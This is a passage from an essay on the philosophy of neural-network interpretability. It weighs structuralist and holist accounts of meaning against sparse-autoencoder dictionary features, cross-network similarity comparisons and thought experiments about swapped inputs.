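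Grindrod thinks this view is not currently plausible. Rebuilding an activation from dictionary features doesn't show that the features are parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many of the strips would be identical and could be reused to rebuild other words, but the strips wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings.

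The features found so far also don't look like basic meanings. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where one small model had only four noticeably active features. One responded to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to first-person text about the passage of time, and one to verbs involving the body. The feature for "grow" accounted for most of the word's representation, so the dictionary hardly broke down the word's meaning. A random sample from a larger model included features for salt, air conditioning and pilots' credentials.

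Larger dictionaries may produce features that are even less like basic concepts, because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. A small dictionary might have features for three colours and two shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have a separate feature for each of the six combinations and use only one. Training can also replace a feature for women's names with one for "women's names other than Lily", which few people would call a basic concept. The autoencoder then uses one fewer feature whenever Lily appears.

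Composed meanings also face an old objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, it is hard to say what the something else means without "coloured", because anything that picks out red already picks out a colour. Grindrod adds that dictionary features vary in strength, and it is unclear what half the usual amount of "royal" would mean. He doesn't claim to resolve this.

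Grindrod proposes treating dictionary features and words as nodes in one network, instead of placing the features beneath the words. Nodes closer in meaning would have stronger links. This keeps the holistic picture only if the features are countable. Dictionary features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, and it is hard to see how to draw them as nodes. Grindrod replies that no meaningful feature should lie halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features are close together in one model.

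Grindrod's network needs gaps between its nodes, and countability doesn't guarantee them. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but there is always another fraction between any two of them. Grindrod's evidence for gaps comes from intuitions about meaning, not from the model. An experimenter could look for gaps in the model by moving an activation in small steps from one feature to another and checking whether the output changes suddenly. For some units the output may change gradually, as the sound did when Choi and colleagues added more and more of the voicing vector to a speech model's activations.

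Grindrod cites Lewis Smith for a related concern, that some dictionary features may be composites of others. A network's representations also may not consist entirely of such features, even if those features are well chosen. Even if some variables lie along directions, others may not. For example, a chess program may prefer one move because it has searched thousands of continuations, without storing the reason as a separate element.

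Other units may have no meaning in isolation. Suppose a network counts how many times it has repeated a step. The count matters to the calculation but needn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a label based on the texts that activate the counter would probably be wrong. Such a counter supports the structuralist view better than any word does, because its role in the calculation seems to be its only content.

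### Can any collection have the same structure?

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. A description might specify only that four things form a chain, with some relation holding between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth. A cup, a key, a coin and a stamp fit this description, because we can define a relation that holds between the cup and the key, the key and the coin, and the coin and the stamp, and between no other pairs. We could do the same with any four objects, so we learn only how many things there are from the description.

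A table of similarities between ten digits has the same weakness if nobody says what "similarity" measures. Any ten objects would fit it, because someone could assign the numbers in the table to pairs of them. Sutter and colleagues rely on a similar freedom in their proof that an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

The usual reply is that only real relations count, and causal relations are the main candidates. This reply works unusually well for neural networks, because an experimenter can raise one neuron's activation and measure the effect on another. Listing a cup and a key as a pair doesn't make either affect the other. But cosine similarity alone isn't a causal relation. Two directions can be close together even if no later layer uses either of them, so interventions are needed to show that the similarities in a Gram matrix reflect causal relations.

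A structuralist who gives this reply must also give up the claim that a pure pattern of relations is enough, because calling a relation causal specifies what kind of relation it is, not just what pattern it forms. The structuralist can still hold that units consist of relations.

### Can two networks share a unit?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection to holism in the 1990s. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, any difference between two vocabularies gives every word a different meaning. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary, so no two people would mean the same thing, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate. For neural networks, holism would imply that two language models never share a unit for the plural, because some of their other units always differ.

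The natural reply is that the meanings need only be similar. The philosopher Paul Churchland described the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space where similar contents are close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that everything is similar to everything else in some respect, and that someone has to choose which properties form the dimensions of the space. It was also unclear how to compare points in two spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

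Churchland later proposed a mathematical way to make such comparisons, and Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tested the idea on artificial networks in 2000. Their method compares distances within each network, so the networks needn't have the same number of neurons. For example, suppose two networks represent three colours like this:

| | Network with two neurons | Network with three neurons |
|---|---|---|
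| Red | (0, 0) | (5, 5, 5) |
| Orange | (1, 0) | (5, 5, 7) |
| Blue | (0, 2) | (5, 9, 5) |

In the first network, the distance is 1 between red and orange, 2 between red and blue, and about 2.24 between orange and blue. In the second, the distances are twice as long, at 2, 4 and about 4.47. The colours therefore have the same relative positions even though none of the original numbers match.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different numbers of neurons and different input encodings on the same classification task. The networks still arrived at similar patterns of distances. Townsend (2023) has since extended the method to networks with more varied settings to evaluate Churchland's account and several alternatives.

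The result answers the objection that nobody can define similarity between different networks. But it doesn't show that similar positions have the same content, because every network had the same task, and any common content could have come from that task. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing patterns of similarity can also lead to incorrect conclusions about how systems work.

Grindrod and colleagues use the same idea to defend holism about words. They distinguish absolute instability, in which words move around the space, from differential instability, in which the distances between words change. Only differential instability matters for communication, because a word's meaning depends on which words are near it. This also lets us compare spaces of different sizes by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

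To see how unstable such relations are, researchers counted which words occurred near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only 5,317 different words. The word closest to "know" was "understand", with a similarity of 0.95, and "see" and "think" also ranked high. The researchers then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and ran a similar test with word2vec on Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. They report that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it.

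A holist can therefore accept that every new text changes many meanings slightly. But then whether two models share a unit becomes a matter of degree. A researcher who claims that two models have the same unit for the plural has to say how similar the units' relations are and how much similarity is enough.

### What the relations leave out

Suppose two devices contain small neural networks with identical weights. One network gets its input from a thermometer and the other from a light meter. The neurons have the same relations in both networks, including causal ones, but a neuron that tracks temperature in one device tracks brightness in the other. Causal relations within the network, which were enough to answer Newman's objection, don't distinguish these two devices.

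An image model is connected to the outside world through pixels, whose values measure light, and a speech model is connected through recordings. The voicing vector in WavLM seems to have phonetic content besides its place in the system of English contrasts, since the model's analogies also worked in languages with phones that English lacks.

A language model's link to the outside world is weaker. If we swapped "left" and "right" everywhere in the training text, swapped the two tokens' starting lists of numbers, and trained the same model from otherwise the same starting weights, the internal calculations would be identical. The only difference would be which token goes with which list of numbers. A structuralist could reply that nothing important has changed, just as replacing a lost chess knight with a button doesn't change the game. That is fair if the model only produces text, but the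 swap matters if the model gives directions to a driver, because people use "left" for a particular side.

The outputs that training rewards also help determine a unit's content. In Lässig's digit networks, an output neuron stands for 4 because training required it to be active for pictures labelled 4.

deontologistics makes a similar point about language in objecting to Weatherby, using terms from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Looking out of the window and saying "It's raining" is a move into language, and picking up an umbrella on hearing it is a move out. Between them come inferences from one sentence to another, which the review considers the most important part of meaning. A parrot that says "That's red!" whenever it sees something red has a reliable link to the world. But it doesn't understand "red", because it can't infer that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. On this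 view, a word needs its relations to other words, but they aren't all it needs.

The experimenter's choice of contrast, such as a different landmark or a different language, determines which of an activation's effects the experimenter measures, and therefore which label the unit gets. It doesn't change what the network does with the activation.

### Identified by relations, or made of them?

We can identify a unit by its relations even if it is more than those relations. For example, we can identify an acid by its effect on litmus paper, but the acid also has its own chemistry. The question is whether a unit in a neural network has anything comparable to that chemistry.

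The particular numbers that make up a learned unit matter little, though they are the obvious candidate for content besides its relations. In principle, someone could rotate a language model's residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that every output stayed the same. The directions would have new coordinates but the same functions. Saussure's claim that the sounds of a language need only differ from one another fits this case well.

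The rotation preserves how each direction relates to the other directions, to the inputs and to the outputs. If all of these count as relations, nothing in the experiments so far requires a unit to have any other content. But the thermometer and the light meter show that relations between units, the only ones that count on the strict reading of Saussure, don't account for all of a unit's content.

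The same disagreement could arise over a speech model. Suppose someone trained one on English in which every [b] had been swapped with [pʰ], so that "pin" sounded like "bin" and vice versa. The model would still need to distinguish the same words, and the unit that distinguished "pin" from "bin" could have the same relations to other units as in a model trained on ordinary English, but it would respond to the opposite sound. A strict structuralist would call it the same unit and a phonetician would call it a different one, even if they agreed on every measurement.
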